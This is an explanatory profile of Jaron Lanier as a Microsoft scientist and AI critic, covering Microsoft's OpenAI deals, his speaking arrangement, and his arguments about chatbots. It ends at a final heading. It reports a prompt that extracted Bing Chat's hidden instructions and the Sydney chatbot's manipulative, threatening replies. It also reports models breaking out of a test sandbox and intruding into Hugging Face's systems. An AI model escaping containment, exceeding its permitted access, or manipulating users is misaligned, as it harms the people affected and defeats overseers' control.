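# Jaron Lanier as a Microsoft scientist and a critic of the AI industry

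## What is Lanier's job at Microsoft, and what did the company invest in AI?

Jaron Lanier (born 1960) is an American computer scientist, author and musician, known for his early work on virtual reality (VR), which surrounds a user with a computer-generated scene, usually through a headset. In the 1980s he founded VPL Research, the first company to sell VR products, and led the team that built the first virtual worlds that several people could use at once. He may also have coined the term "virtual reality". Microsoft's profile, *Jaron Lanier*, says he "probably coined" it. The *Brief Biography of Jaron Lanier* on his own website says in one paragraph that he coined it and in a later one that he "either coined or popularized" it. The general public knows him better as a writer. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) and *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he criticized an internet economy in which companies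 collect people's work and data without paying them. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), he criticized social media. All three books came out while he was working for Microsoft.

Lanier's title at Microsoft is Prime Unifying Scientist. The title is a joke, because the initials of "Office of the Chief Technology Officer, Prime Unifying Scientist", his department and title together, spell "Octopus". Microsoft attributes this to his fascination with the nervous systems of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. The title reveals little about his work, but it places him in a central office under the chief technology officer (Kevin Scott at the time of the 2023 events below), rather than in a group that builds and sells a product.

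Lanier has been associated with Microsoft for about twenty years, though accounts differ on when he started. His *Brief Biography* lists him as Scholar at Large at Microsoft Live Labs from 2006 to 2009, then as Interdisciplinary Scientist at Microsoft Research from 2009. On an early question-and-answer page, he wrote that he had held the job for about half a year. That matches the biography if he wrote the page within months of arriving in 2006. If he wrote it around 2010, he was presumably counting from the second post and considered the first a looser arrangement, which would fit the other positions he held in Berkeley during the first post. The biography gives no date for the Octopus title, but he was using it by January 2023, when it appeared in a note under one of his essays, along with a statement that he does not speak for the company.

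### How close he is to the AI products

Lanier (2023) opens that essay, written for the magazine *Tablet*, with another joke. He explains that he is announcing a Jewish view of AI in his first sentence to confuse the bots that people ask to imitate his style, "especially the bots I work on". According to World Science Festival's *Jaron Lanier*, a speaker's biography, he "helps lead the company's development and implementation of artificial intelligence systems". This suggests a more senior role than the joke does, where he sounds like a researcher who tinkers with the programs. His publications are the best way to check both descriptions.

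*Steps towards prompt-based creation of virtual worlds* (Roberts, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2022), the earliest relevant paper, came out about two weeks before ChatGPT. The researchers connected two of OpenAI's large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer text, to Unity, a program for making video games. One model, GPT-3, produces prose, and the other, Codex, produces computer code. Their demonstration was a VR version of the old tennis game Pong in which players change the ball and the paddles by speaking. If the ball is a salmon and the paddle is a knife, then when they collide the system gives GPT-3 an unfinished sentence about the collision, gets back "sushi", and uses scripts from Codex to replace the ball with a 3D model of sushi from an online library. Fire against ice gave water, and "family" against "time" gave "memory". Results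 for larger scenes were inconsistent. When asked for a jungle, Codex sometimes got stuck adding one tree after another. The researchers didn't score the system because they knew of no benchmark that fitted. VR content is slow and expensive to make, and since the 1980s Lanier has wanted people inside a virtual world to be able to change it on the spot.

A year later, *LLMR* (De La Torre, Fang and colleagues, 2023), with Lanier again the last-named author, took the idea much further. LLMR (Large Language Model for Mixed Reality) turns a typed request, such as one for a cat that chases a mouse, into a working 3D scene in Unity in about a minute. It divides the job among several copies of GPT, each with its own standing instructions. A Planner breaks the request into steps, a Scene Analyzer summarises what is already in the scene, a Skill Library picks out any special abilities the step needs,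 a Builder writes the code, and an Inspector checks the code for errors before it runs. The team tested the system without the Planner on two sets of 150 requests, one for an empty scene and one for a bathroom with about 35 objects, and ran each set five times. The share of outputs whose code failed to compile or threw an error when run was 20.5% of plain GPT-4's share in the empty scene and 25.2% of it in the bathroom. Much of the gain seems to come from the Inspector. Adding it alone to a GPT-4 that already had worked examples cut errors in the empty scene from 45.0% to 13.1%. On 80 longer requests of about five steps each, LLMR completed 77.5% from start to finish, against 28.8% for plain GPT-4. It was slower, taking about 91 seconds per request in the empty scene against GPT-4's 35. The team concedes that the error measure is narrow, since code can run perfectly and still not make a room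 "more uplifting". To judge quality they relied on 11 users, who liked the system and would use it again. They advise against using LLMR for work that needs precise control.

So "the bots I work on" is fair if "work on" means research that builds on OpenAI's models. Lanier has co-written several more papers in this line of research, including one on animating characters from text. It is harder to tell how much of the building he did himself. Last place in an author list often goes to a senior adviser, and the three researchers who shared first authorship of LLMR came from MIT and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with Microsoft affiliations for the project. The festival's stronger claim has no comparable support. Microsoft's own profile, the obvious place to find such a role, contains no mention of AI. He may well advise colleagues on products without a public record, and the chief technology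 officer's office would be a natural place to do it from. But neither paper concerns a product that Microsoft sells or ties him to Bing Chat.

### What Microsoft put into OpenAI

The models in both papers came from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft was already a major backer, having invested in 2019 and 2021. On 23 January 2023, the day after Lanier's *Tablet* essay appeared, the two companies announced a third round, which Microsoft (2023) described as a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". Microsoft did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023). It promised more supercomputers for OpenAI's research, and each company was free to sell the resulting technology on its own. OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still controlled by a non-profit and remained a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors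 can earn.

In October 2025 a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, replaced OpenAI's capped-profit company. Microsoft (2025) reported that it held roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Under the contract, OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks.

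That provision lasted six months, until Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. Microsoft's licence to the models became non-exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described this as the end of an arrangement that had lifted Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. Amazon had already agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026).

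Figures for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI depend on whether they count money committed or money paid. Quartz reports more than $13 billion since 2019. The company's annual report for the year to June 2026 lists a commitment of $13 billion, of which $11.9 billion has been paid so far, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish news article. Microsoft also put $5 billion into OpenAI's rival Anthropic in November 2025, according to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's July results, and still held about 27% of OpenAI at that point.

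By late 2026, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI mattered more than the money it was putting in. Its commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June, about 7% of its total revenue, and $10 billion, or about 11%, in the quarter to 30 September. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that the quarterly figure is more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Most of the benefit now comes from sales, and the OpenAI investment itself added only $207 million to that quarter's net income of $36.6 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Anyone at Microsoft who criticises OpenAI in 2026 is therefore criticising one of the company's largest customers as well as one of its investments.

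### Bing Chat and the Sydney episode

On 7 February, two weeks after the 2023 announcement, Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, Bing Chat, that ran on an OpenAI model. The first entry after the launch in *Notes from Bing Chat*, a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), is a 10 February report on how a carefully worded request had made the chatbot disclose its hidden instructions. By 15 February, Willison was writing about a reply that read "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

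Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, had the exchange with the chatbot that made the paper's front page. Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the chatbot's replies gave its name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine, declared love for Roose and described his marriage as unhappy. A Microsoft spokesperson said Sydney was the code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020.

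Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, blamed very long sessions, which could "confuse the underlying chat model" and produce a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft capped the number of exchanges, and Bing began to decline questions about Sydney or its feelings. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer in whose office Lanier works, told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, since such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That defence is hard to reconcile with a post on Microsoft's own support forum from 23 November 2022, almost eleven weeks before the launch. In it, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, quoted replies from Sydney such as "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble what Roose and others saw later. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry,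 at first thought the post was a hoax, because it seemed too embarrassing for Microsoft to have known and gone ahead.

### "There is no A.I." and data dignity

Lanier had set out his view of chatbots before Bing Chat was released to the public. He says "there is no A.I.", meaning that there is no new being behind programs such as ChatGPT, and he reused the phrase as the title of a *New Yorker* essay in April 2023. In the *Tablet* essay, he describes these programs as a new kind of "social collaboration", a way of mashing up what many people have written and drawn. He expects them to be useful but objects to the mystique around them. Lanier does not think "AI is a thing", yet for six months from October 2025 his employer, Microsoft, had a contract in which payments depended on experts certifying that AGI had arrived.

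The proposal that follows from this, data dignity, is that people whose work feeds a digital system should be identified, credited and in some cases paid. It depends on provenance, a record or calculation of which human sources most influenced a particular AI output. Lanier's model in the *Tablet* essay is the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish law and commentary whose page layout shows who is commenting. He sees no reason why a program that synthesises new art should hide the artists it drew on most. He offers no method there for tracing sources inside a language model, and without one nobody could work out whom to credit or how much to pay.

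## What has Lanier said about speaking for himself and not for Microsoft?

Lanier says he has an agreement with Microsoft that lets him say what he thinks, including criticism of the company, as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it. At first he described something looser than an agreement, and over the years his account has become more flattering to Microsoft.

### From tolerance to encouragement

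Lanier's earliest statement on this is in *Some Q & A concerning Jaron and Microsoft*, a page he wrote about half a year into the job. It dates from late 2009 or the first half of 2010, not 2006, because it praises Windows 7 and mentions Natal, Microsoft's code name for its Kinect motion-sensing camera. *You Are Not a Gadget* came out around the same time. On whether Microsoft had influenced the book, he wrote that it gave his personal opinion and that nobody at the company read it before he sent it to the publisher. He added that people there knew roughly what to expect because the book grew out of essays he had already published.

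This is weaker evidence of freedom than it looks, because Lanier also wrote that when he finished the book he had no idea he would become so closely involved with Microsoft. The company therefore had less reason to vet the manuscript than it would have had later. He mentioned no agreement, writing only that he doubted any other major technology company would "tolerate someone like me writing the way I do", which he took as a good sign about Microsoft's culture. At that point he kept his two activities apart by making technology in his job and leaving "the very biggest picture" to his books. He and his colleagues didn't usually talk about the book. When they did, a typical colleague strongly agreed with some parts and strongly disagreed with others.

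By April 2018 Lanier was calling the arrangement an agreement. Noah Kulwin (2018) interviewed him for "The Internet Apologizes", a series on *New York* magazine's technology site, Select All. The published transcript opens with Lanier interrupting to say that he wasn't representing Microsoft. He said he had "an agreement within which I'm able to be an independent public intellectual", even if that meant criticising the company. He then apologised for interrupting and said he had "really just wanted to get that down". He was already describing both his freedom to criticise Microsoft and the condition that he not speak for it, five years before ChatGPT and Bing Chat made the company a subject of most of his interviews.

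In May 2023, Florence Read of the British website UnHerd asked Lanier whether working at Microsoft made it easier for him to take a calm view of AI. He replied that he and Microsoft had "come to an accord" that gave him "what you might call, academic freedom". He said that he speaks his mind and doesn't speak for the company, "and we make that distinction". He described himself as a critic inside the castle, while others stand outside and throw stones at it, and he thinks people are needed in both positions. He also conceded that "one is always somewhat compromised".

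The comparison with academic freedom is generous, because at a university that freedom usually rests on written rules, and often on tenure, which makes it hard to dismiss a professor for an unpopular opinion. Lanier mentioned no such protection. He didn't tell Read whether the accord was in writing, whether it would survive a change of management, or who would settle a dispute over an essay. He may have meant only that nobody tells him what to write, which is worth having but is easier to take away than a professor's academic freedom.

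Lanier described the agreement in May 2026 on StarTalk, a podcast hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, after Tyson asked whether anyone else could ever have the title Prime Unifying Scientist (transcript in Pangambam, 2026). Lanier said he can speak his mind, "including being encouraged to criticize the company itself", as long as he is clear that he isn't speaking for Microsoft. He added that "somehow they haven't imploded".

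"Encouraged" is the one real change since 2018, when the agreement allowed him to criticise Microsoft. Now, by his account, someone at Microsoft wants him to. He didn't say who, or give an example. This is one word from a relaxed conversation, said moments after the joke about the octopus, so it is weak evidence. But if he meant it literally, it is a considerable claim about Microsoft, and people can check it by seeing whether he has criticised the company.

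He has also hoped for years that other companies will copy the arrangement, though it isn't clear what they should copy. He told Read that a few other figures at Microsoft now "at least somewhat speak their minds". He hoped that a company that succeeds while allowing "essentially free speech within its research community" would set a precedent, and he named Google, Meta and Apple as companies that could do more. On StarTalk he wished for more people in the industry "with that role". Giving a handful of well-known people a role like his would be a much smaller concession for a company than allowing free speech across a research community, which would cover thousands of employees, most of them unknown to the public.

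### The disclaimer in print and in person

Readers usually see the agreement as a short disclaimer. For example, *Tablet*'s author note includes the statement that he "does not speak for the company". In March 2023, Simon Hattenstone of *The Guardian* wrote in an interview, which REDEF reposted, that Lanier "makes it clear that today he is talking on his own behalf". Even so, they had planned to start the interview on Teams, Microsoft's videoconferencing program, so that Lanier could demonstrate a recent invention of his that makes people on a call appear to be in the same room. The demonstration failed because Lanier couldn't see Hattenstone at all, and they moved to Zoom, a competitor.

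Lanier's author biography in *The New Yorker* separates his views from Microsoft's, and he comments on it in a note on his home page, beside recordings of his music. He says the biography "reflects the need to keep my thoughts separate from Microsoft" when he writes about technology, but "comes off weirdly" when he writes about something else. He had written an essay for the magazine about his musical instruments, and it insists on a single biography per author. He doesn't say whether the need is a condition set by Microsoft, a precaution by the magazine or his own preference. The note suggests that he regards the separation as a rule for his writing on technology and finds it a slight nuisance elsewhere.

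He makes the same distinction in public. In February 2024 he appeared with the physicist Brian Greene at a World Science Festival event, which the broadcasting industry site NAB Amplify reported on. He told Greene that plenty of people at Microsoft "wouldn't accept everything I say", and added, "So this is just me." He then credited Microsoft, OpenAI and the "broader community" for their serious work on guardrails, measures meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. He said that work was why nothing terrible had happened in the first year and a half of AI.

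He may well believe this, and he is free to praise his employer under the agreement as he describes it. But a listener who has just heard "this is just me" is likely to take the defence of Microsoft and its partner that followed as an independent opinion, even though Lanier never needed special permission to give it.

### Where the two voices run together

"There is no A.I." appeared in *The New Yorker* on 20 April 2023. Six days later Microsoft added it to the publications on its research website. The listing consists of the title, the name of the magazine and a one-sentence summary, with no note that the author speaks for himself. The data record behind the listing files the essay under economics and gives "Microsoft" as the organisation. It also marks the essay as Microsoft's intellectual property, but that would be a surprising claim about a magazine article, so it is probably a default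 setting in the form.

Microsoft lists the essay among its own research, although Lanier keeps his thoughts on technology separate from the company. Research institutions, including universities, routinely list their staff's work without endorsing all of it. But someone who finds the essay on Microsoft's site has no way of knowing that he makes this separation.

People who invite Lanier to speak also blur the distinction between his views and Microsoft's, usually by using his job title. At a December 2023 event, shown in WIRED's *The Future According to Jaron Lanier* (2023), he was introduced as Prime Unifying Scientist at Microsoft and as a critic of Silicon Valley. According to the summary on UX Magazine's podcast page *Questioning Everything*, he rejects terms such as "AGI" "as the Prime Unifying Scientist at Microsoft", which makes a personal opinion sound like part of the job. The 2026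 StarTalk episode has two nearly identical blurbs. He is a "computer scientist" on the show's own page, *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier*, and a "Microsoft scientist" in a podcast listing. Lanier presumably wrote none of these descriptions, and he can't correct every host. The title also gives audiences a reason to listen, because a critic of the industry who works at Microsoft is unusual.

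Lanier's views on data dignity are harder to separate from Microsoft's work. In the 2019 episode *Kevin Scott*, Microsoft's chief technology officer told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people on his team were working on the idea with Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, and he explained it much as Lanier does.

Scott was less sure that it would work. Asked whether anyone could measure each person's contribution, he answered, "I don't know, it's hard." He said that outsiders can't see well enough how companies use the data, and that one person's data is worth little until someone combines it with a great deal more, when it becomes hard to tell whose data produced the value. None of this made data dignity Microsoft policy. But saying only that Lanier "does not speak for the company" when he argues for it leaves out that his employer has had staff working on the idea.

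### Microsoft's side of the agreement

Microsoft has been friendly to Lanier in public. Scott called him "one of the most interesting human beings on the planet". In March 2019 he had Lanier as a guest on his podcast, *Behind the Tech*, and the episode description mentioned Lanier's fear that the present internet "may be destroying societies, democracies and economies". Microsoft's profile of him mentions his critiques of the "advertising business model" and his proposals for a different digital economy. The company doesn't seem embarrassed by these opinions, since it advertises them, although they concern the internet as a whole and don't single out Microsoft.

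The profile has no disclaimer and does not mention an agreement. No public statement from Microsoft, Scott or chief executive Satya Nadella appears to confirm the agreement or describe its terms, which are known only from Lanier.

Lanier is probably telling the truth about the basic terms. He described the same condition in 2018, 2023 and 2026, in interviews that Microsoft could easily have corrected, and he still works there. But all this would also fit a long habit of leaving him alone, with no formal agreement. It also does little to support the word "encouraged", since a company can tolerate criticism for years without wanting it.

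Because of the disclaimer, nobody can fairly quote Lanier's view of chatbots as Microsoft's, and Microsoft doesn't have to answer for it. His statement that nobody at Microsoft read his work in advance applies only to one book, which he finished before he became closely involved with the company. When he described the agreement to Kulwin, Read and Tyson, he didn't say whether anyone at Microsoft sees his essays before they're published, or whether he avoids certain subjects.

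He also described it to them as a freedom to give opinions, but employees of technology companies know facts too, such as test results, product plans and contract terms. Most companies expect their staff to keep these confidential, and he may have the same obligation. In the *Guardian* interview, for example, Hattenstone opened with stories of chatbots that declare their love and try to break up marriages, a few weeks after Sydney had done both. There is no sign that Lanier knew about the earlier testing in India or the November forum post about it. If he had known and kept quiet, his statement that he was talking on his own behalf would still have been accurate.

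## What has Lanier said about ChatGPT, Bing Chat and OpenAI?

Lanier has said a lot about ChatGPT and the models behind it, less about OpenAI as a company, and almost nothing about Bing Chat by name. Most of his comments follow from one argument he made at length in "There Is No A.I.", his April 2023 New Yorker essay.

### The argument of "There Is No A.I."

Lanier starts from the practical concern that people who misunderstand a technology will manage it badly. He describes GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as something like a much larger Wikipedia mashed together with statistics. The model records how words occur together across a vast amount of text written by people, and it uses those correlations to answer whatever someone types. This mixing of text is now controlled well enough to give usable results, which Lanier calls an achievement worth celebrating. But he thinks it brings out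 connections between things people had already made, and he sees no need to assume that a new mind is involved.

People who take the program for a creature will ask what it wants and try to persuade it to behave. Lanier compares this to outwitting a genie, because engineers add vague protections and users look for ways around them. He also thinks a large model has no label to consult for what it "wants" or for when it is manipulating someone, only what he calls a "giant ocean of jello". If engineers made the model explain itself, they would need a second black box to interpret the first, and so on.

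Lanier's proposed solution, data dignity, is to look for the people whose work shaped a model's output instead of looking for ideas inside the model. If a parent asked for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats, a provenance calculation would identify the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers whose work mattered most to the result. This would show whom to credit. It would also help with control, since engineers who knew which texts a nasty reply drew on could reduce their influence. Lanier doesn't expect to trace everyone, since billions of people contributed ordinary grammar. He would start with the few who contributed something distinctive. He presented the same idea at Berkeley that September as a way to make safety and fairness more concrete, according to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023).

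The essay's title is bolder than its argument. Lanier says colleagues who await a deeper intelligence may not be wrong, but "we can't be sure". In a short explainer, USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he calls the two ways of thinking equivalent from a strict technical point of view. He went further on a podcast at the end of 2025, Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, saying there was "no absolute truth to one or the other". There he traced the choice to a rivalry of the 1950s. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who later became Lanier's mentor, thought of computers as things that would come alive, while Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, thought of them as parts of a network that includes people.

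If neither view is truer, Lanier has to show that his works better. He offered Beauty at Work one piece of evidence, saying that Microsoft's customers get clearer answers when they follow his advice to ask a chatbot what has worked for other people instead of treating it as an oracle. He gave no figures, and a customer could follow this advice and still believe that the chatbot is conscious.

In the UnHerd interview, Read raised a harder objection, that calling the technology human might just be a way to feel better about something nobody controls. Lanier replied that his view is the more demanding one, because awe at an alien intelligence excuses people from responsibility, while seeing the technology as a human project leaves engineers and regulators with work to do.

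### What he likes about chatbots and what he fears

In his *Tablet* essay, Lanier called ChatGPT "relatively simple and early" and wrote that programs of similar power already existed, but that the chat format was more theatrical. At the WIRED event in December 2023, he said ChatGPT may have succeeded because chat is familiar and because people, who have to forgive each other a lot in conversation, forgave the program too. He said he could convince the audience that he knew the reason, "but I'd be lying".

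Lanier likes what the models can do. Software has always been rigid, and in the *New Yorker* essay he describes the misery of watching someone at a doctor's front desk struggle to do what the software requires. A more flexible program could rebuild a website on the spot for a colour-blind visitor. He also praises the models for sparing programmers the dullest parts of their work. At a World Science Festival event, he called the output of programs like ChatGPT a collaboration that is "in many ways more useful than previous collaborations" (quoted in Pennington, 2024, *Don’t Treat AI Like Pandora’s Box, Warns Jaron Lanier*).

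He finds another advantage in the way chatbots vary their answers. According to Landymore's *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*, he told *The Guardian* in March 2023 that earlier AI mostly chose what people saw on YouTube or Twitter, through a funnel that somebody else controlled. A chatbot gives a different answer each time, he said, which returns "a bit more choice and discernment" to the user. A user who takes the first answer instead of comparing several gains very little from this.

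Lanier told *The Guardian* that the danger from AI is that people become unintelligible to one another, or insane, and "we die through insanity, essentially". In "There Is No A.I." he imagines a hostile government sending everyone convincing videos of their loved ones being tortured. Chaos would follow even if people soon learned that the videos were fake. He also expects companies to use the new models to manipulate people, as they used social media. He told Read that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code", but only if people believe too much in the intelligence of the software.

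That last condition doesn't cover all of Lanier's own examples. A person can panic at a fake video of a relative without thinking a program is intelligent. Lanier argues for labels and a record of where the video came from, which might help, but someone who thinks of AI as a creature could argue for them too.

### Bing Chat and chatbots that turn strange

Public remarks by Lanier that name Bing Chat are hard to find. "There Is No A.I.", published about two months after the Sydney episode, asks what kind of answer people would want if a chatbot seemed "manipulative, mean, weird, or deceptive". Lanier's answer is a list of the sources the chatbot drew on, perhaps a piece of fan fiction or a soap opera. He doesn't mention Bing. A few weeks later he told Read that there had been several famous cases of chatbots "getting really weird with people" and gave the same explanation, again without naming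 a product.

Lanier came closest to commenting on Bing Chat at the WIRED event in December 2023. He said the "GPT world of AI" had been "pretty okay" so far, except for "telling journalists to leave their wives occasionally". This is almost certainly a reference to Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney, which Roose called a "very creepy Valentine's Day conversation" in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). Lanier then corrected himself, saying that some uses of AI in courts and policing worried him, but that this "wasn't our stuff". He didn't say that the chatbot he was referring to was Microsoft's.

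The soap-opera explanation is a plausible guess, since a model that writes a jealous lover's lines must have learned them from somewhere. Lanier told Read that this was "what's going on", yet he told the WIRED audience that nobody could trace an output to its training data, or at least not efficiently. Other chatbots were presumably trained on the same romances and never declared their love to a journalist. A complete explanation would also have to include Microsoft's decisions to allow very long sessions, which it blamed for the behaviour, and to give the chatbot hidden instructions.

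### Sam Altman and the pause letter

In "There Is No A.I.", Lanier calls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "my colleague and friend" and lists him among the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. He told Read that Altman "really liked" the essay and said he mostly agreed with it. Lanier is the only source for this, and he didn't say which parts Altman rejected.

Three years later, Altman sounded much more like the people the essay criticises. On a podcast in July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," using the term for a point at which machines progress faster than humans can predict. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, also quote him as saying he had been waiting for this his whole life. He could still believe that the models are made of human work, but he no longer talks about them the way Lanier would like.

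Lanier has an explanation for this kind of talk in the AI industry, though he doesn't apply it to Altman specifically. In the second part of the conversation, he told Beauty at Work that AI developers grew up on *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* and have no other stories for describing their work. That might explain why they sound excited and frightened at once, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Lanier himself told Read that diagnosing people in this way is of limited use.

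Lanier gave two reasons for not signing the open letter of March 2023, which came from people he knew and asked AI laboratories to halt training of the most powerful models for six months. In the *New Yorker* essay he called the idea "too hazy", because nobody had said what level of progress would allow the pause to end. After years of work on European privacy policy, he thought that nobody could define privacy, so he doubted that rules based on words such as "safety" would work. He told Read that the letter "still mystified the technology" by treating it as an alien entity, which nobody could work out how to regulate.

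The first reason is stronger, because the letter set a length for the pause, and the passage of time doesn't show that a system is safe. The second is less convincing, because a government can stop a company from training a larger model without deciding what the model is. Lanier accepts that fear of extinction is "not unreasonable", so he needs some reason to think that relabelling the technology would work faster than a halt.

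In her question, Read said that Elon Musk and Altman had both signed the letter. Lanier didn't correct her, but that doesn't confirm the claim. It is doubtful that Altman signed, because he would have been publicly asking his own company to stop its main work.

### The Boeing comparison

Lanier's favourite example of a badly managed technology is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing fitted the plane with a module that corrected the flight path automatically. In some circumstances the module worked against the pilots' commands, and two planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people. Lanier told Read that the module was probably useful in general. He blames the way Boeing sold it, trained pilots, wrote the documentation and withheld information from airlines that had paid less. The pilots thought they were doing the right thing and had no way of knowing otherwise.

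In Lanier's comparison, the language model corresponds to the module, and the advertising and instructions around a chatbot to Boeing's sales and training. "The malignancy is in the surrounding material," he said, "not in the core technology". He thinks something really bad becomes more likely if a company tells people its chatbot is an intelligent companion they can date and trust.

The example supports him slightly less well than he thinks. In their 2019 report on the first crash, Indonesia's investigators also faulted the module's design, which relied on a single sensor and so went wrong when that sensor did. A second sensor might have saved the planes, as might better manuals.

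A recent incident raises the same difficulty. According to Riemer and Peter, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This did not happen because a customer misread an advertisement. Lanier could reply that the test and its barriers are also "surrounding material", and that people built them badly. But if everything except the model itself counts as surroundings, he can never find fault with the model, and engineers still need to know why it behaved as it did.

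### AI lovers, and what surrounds the tool

In a March 2025 *New Yorker* essay, "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", Lanier warned about chatbots that people date. *Falling in love with AI?*, a column in the American Christian magazine WORLD, describes the essay. Lanier is also concerned about AI agents, assistants that book meetings and sort email, because someone who spends hours a day with a cheerful helper that remembers everything may come to depend on it emotionally. He thinks AI romance will affect even people who want nothing to do with it, because it will change what everyone expects of love.

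The essay applies "There is no A.I." to romance. If there is nobody in the machine, a user who falls in love with it is dealing with the staff of the company that sells it. "You'll be hiring tech-bro gigolos," Lanier writes. He looks for precedents in the geishas and courtesans who gave powerful men easy company, and finds no evidence that it made their societies more humane. He was more hopeful in 2023, when he liked chatbots for leaving the user to choose among answers, but an assistant that already knows what its user wants leaves less to choose.

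Lanier distinguished the tool from its surroundings most plainly in a lecture at Brown University on 23 April 2026. He said he was "kind of down with" the tool at the core, according to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), but that the cultural, psychological, spiritual, economic and political muddle around it "sucks". He objected to the picture of AI as a "super alien angel" that will save or kill everyone, and he told students not to let AI write their assignments.

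He also gave the audience a new reason to track provenance. Scientists cite each other partly out of fairness and partly so that others can check where a claim came from. Without that chain of references, he said, "we can't have core reality". This is a better argument for scientists than the one about paying artists, because it applies even when nobody wants to be paid.

Lanier has kept to this thesis since. The StarTalk episode that Pangambam transcribed in May 2026 is titled "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)". That month, on a podcast described in Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he discussed a safety method inspired by multi-factor authentication, which asks a user for a second, separate proof of identity. By November he was accusing AI companies of repeating the mistakes of social media and of being "addicted to addiction". He suggested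 that they look for chatbots that don't hook their users, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026).

### Do the models represent ideas?

Lanier usually presents his view as a choice, but he has also made factual claims about the models. He told Read in May 2023 that GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas" and that there is "no fundamental representation inside these things". In December he told the WIRED audience that a program that can tell cats from dogs is a tower of simple statistical measurements, each layer measuring the one below, and that a large model has a tower for almost everything. To make a picture, he said, the program starts from random snow and keeps the changes that satisfy several towers at once, such as those for cat, parachute and banjo. This requires working out how a cat would wear a parachute, which Lanier counts as a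 form of creativity. But he said the program only fills the space between towers that people have already built, and "we shouldn't expect it to grow beyond the towers".

Later evidence counts against Lanier's claim about representation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model they found activity that represented Texas, which the question didn't mention. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so most of the model's workings remain unexplained. Lanier could also say that none of this is meaning, since he thinks nobody knows what meaning is, but then evidence couldn't test his claim.

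In the essay, Lanier proposed tracing a model's output to the people whose work shaped it, on the ground that nobody could find ideas inside the model. If researchers can find some of those ideas, tracing provenance is no longer the only way to understand what happens inside the model, though it would still be the way to decide whom to credit.

Two mathematical results in 2026 challenged the claim about towers. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Days later, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They described its main ideas as "entirely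 generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). If these results only fill a space between towers, that space includes problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades or longer.

Lanier had already made most of his reply at Brown that April. He accepted that AI could lead to new scientific theories, which is more than he seemed to allow in 2023, but insisted that any such insight would rest on the work of real people. He is right, since the models learned mathematics from what mathematicians wrote, and Alpöge was there to guide them. But every human mathematician also learned from others, and nobody concludes from this that a mathematician is only a collaboration.

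Some of what the models learn also has no human author. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) improved by attempting millions of problems and keeping what a proof checker accepted. People wrote the original problems, but not the attempts. Lanier's examples of data dignity are mostly films, pictures and prose, where a reader can imagine the artist behind the output. It is much less clear whom a provenance calculation should credit for a proof step that a program found by trial and error.

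## Does working for Microsoft weaken or strengthen his criticism?

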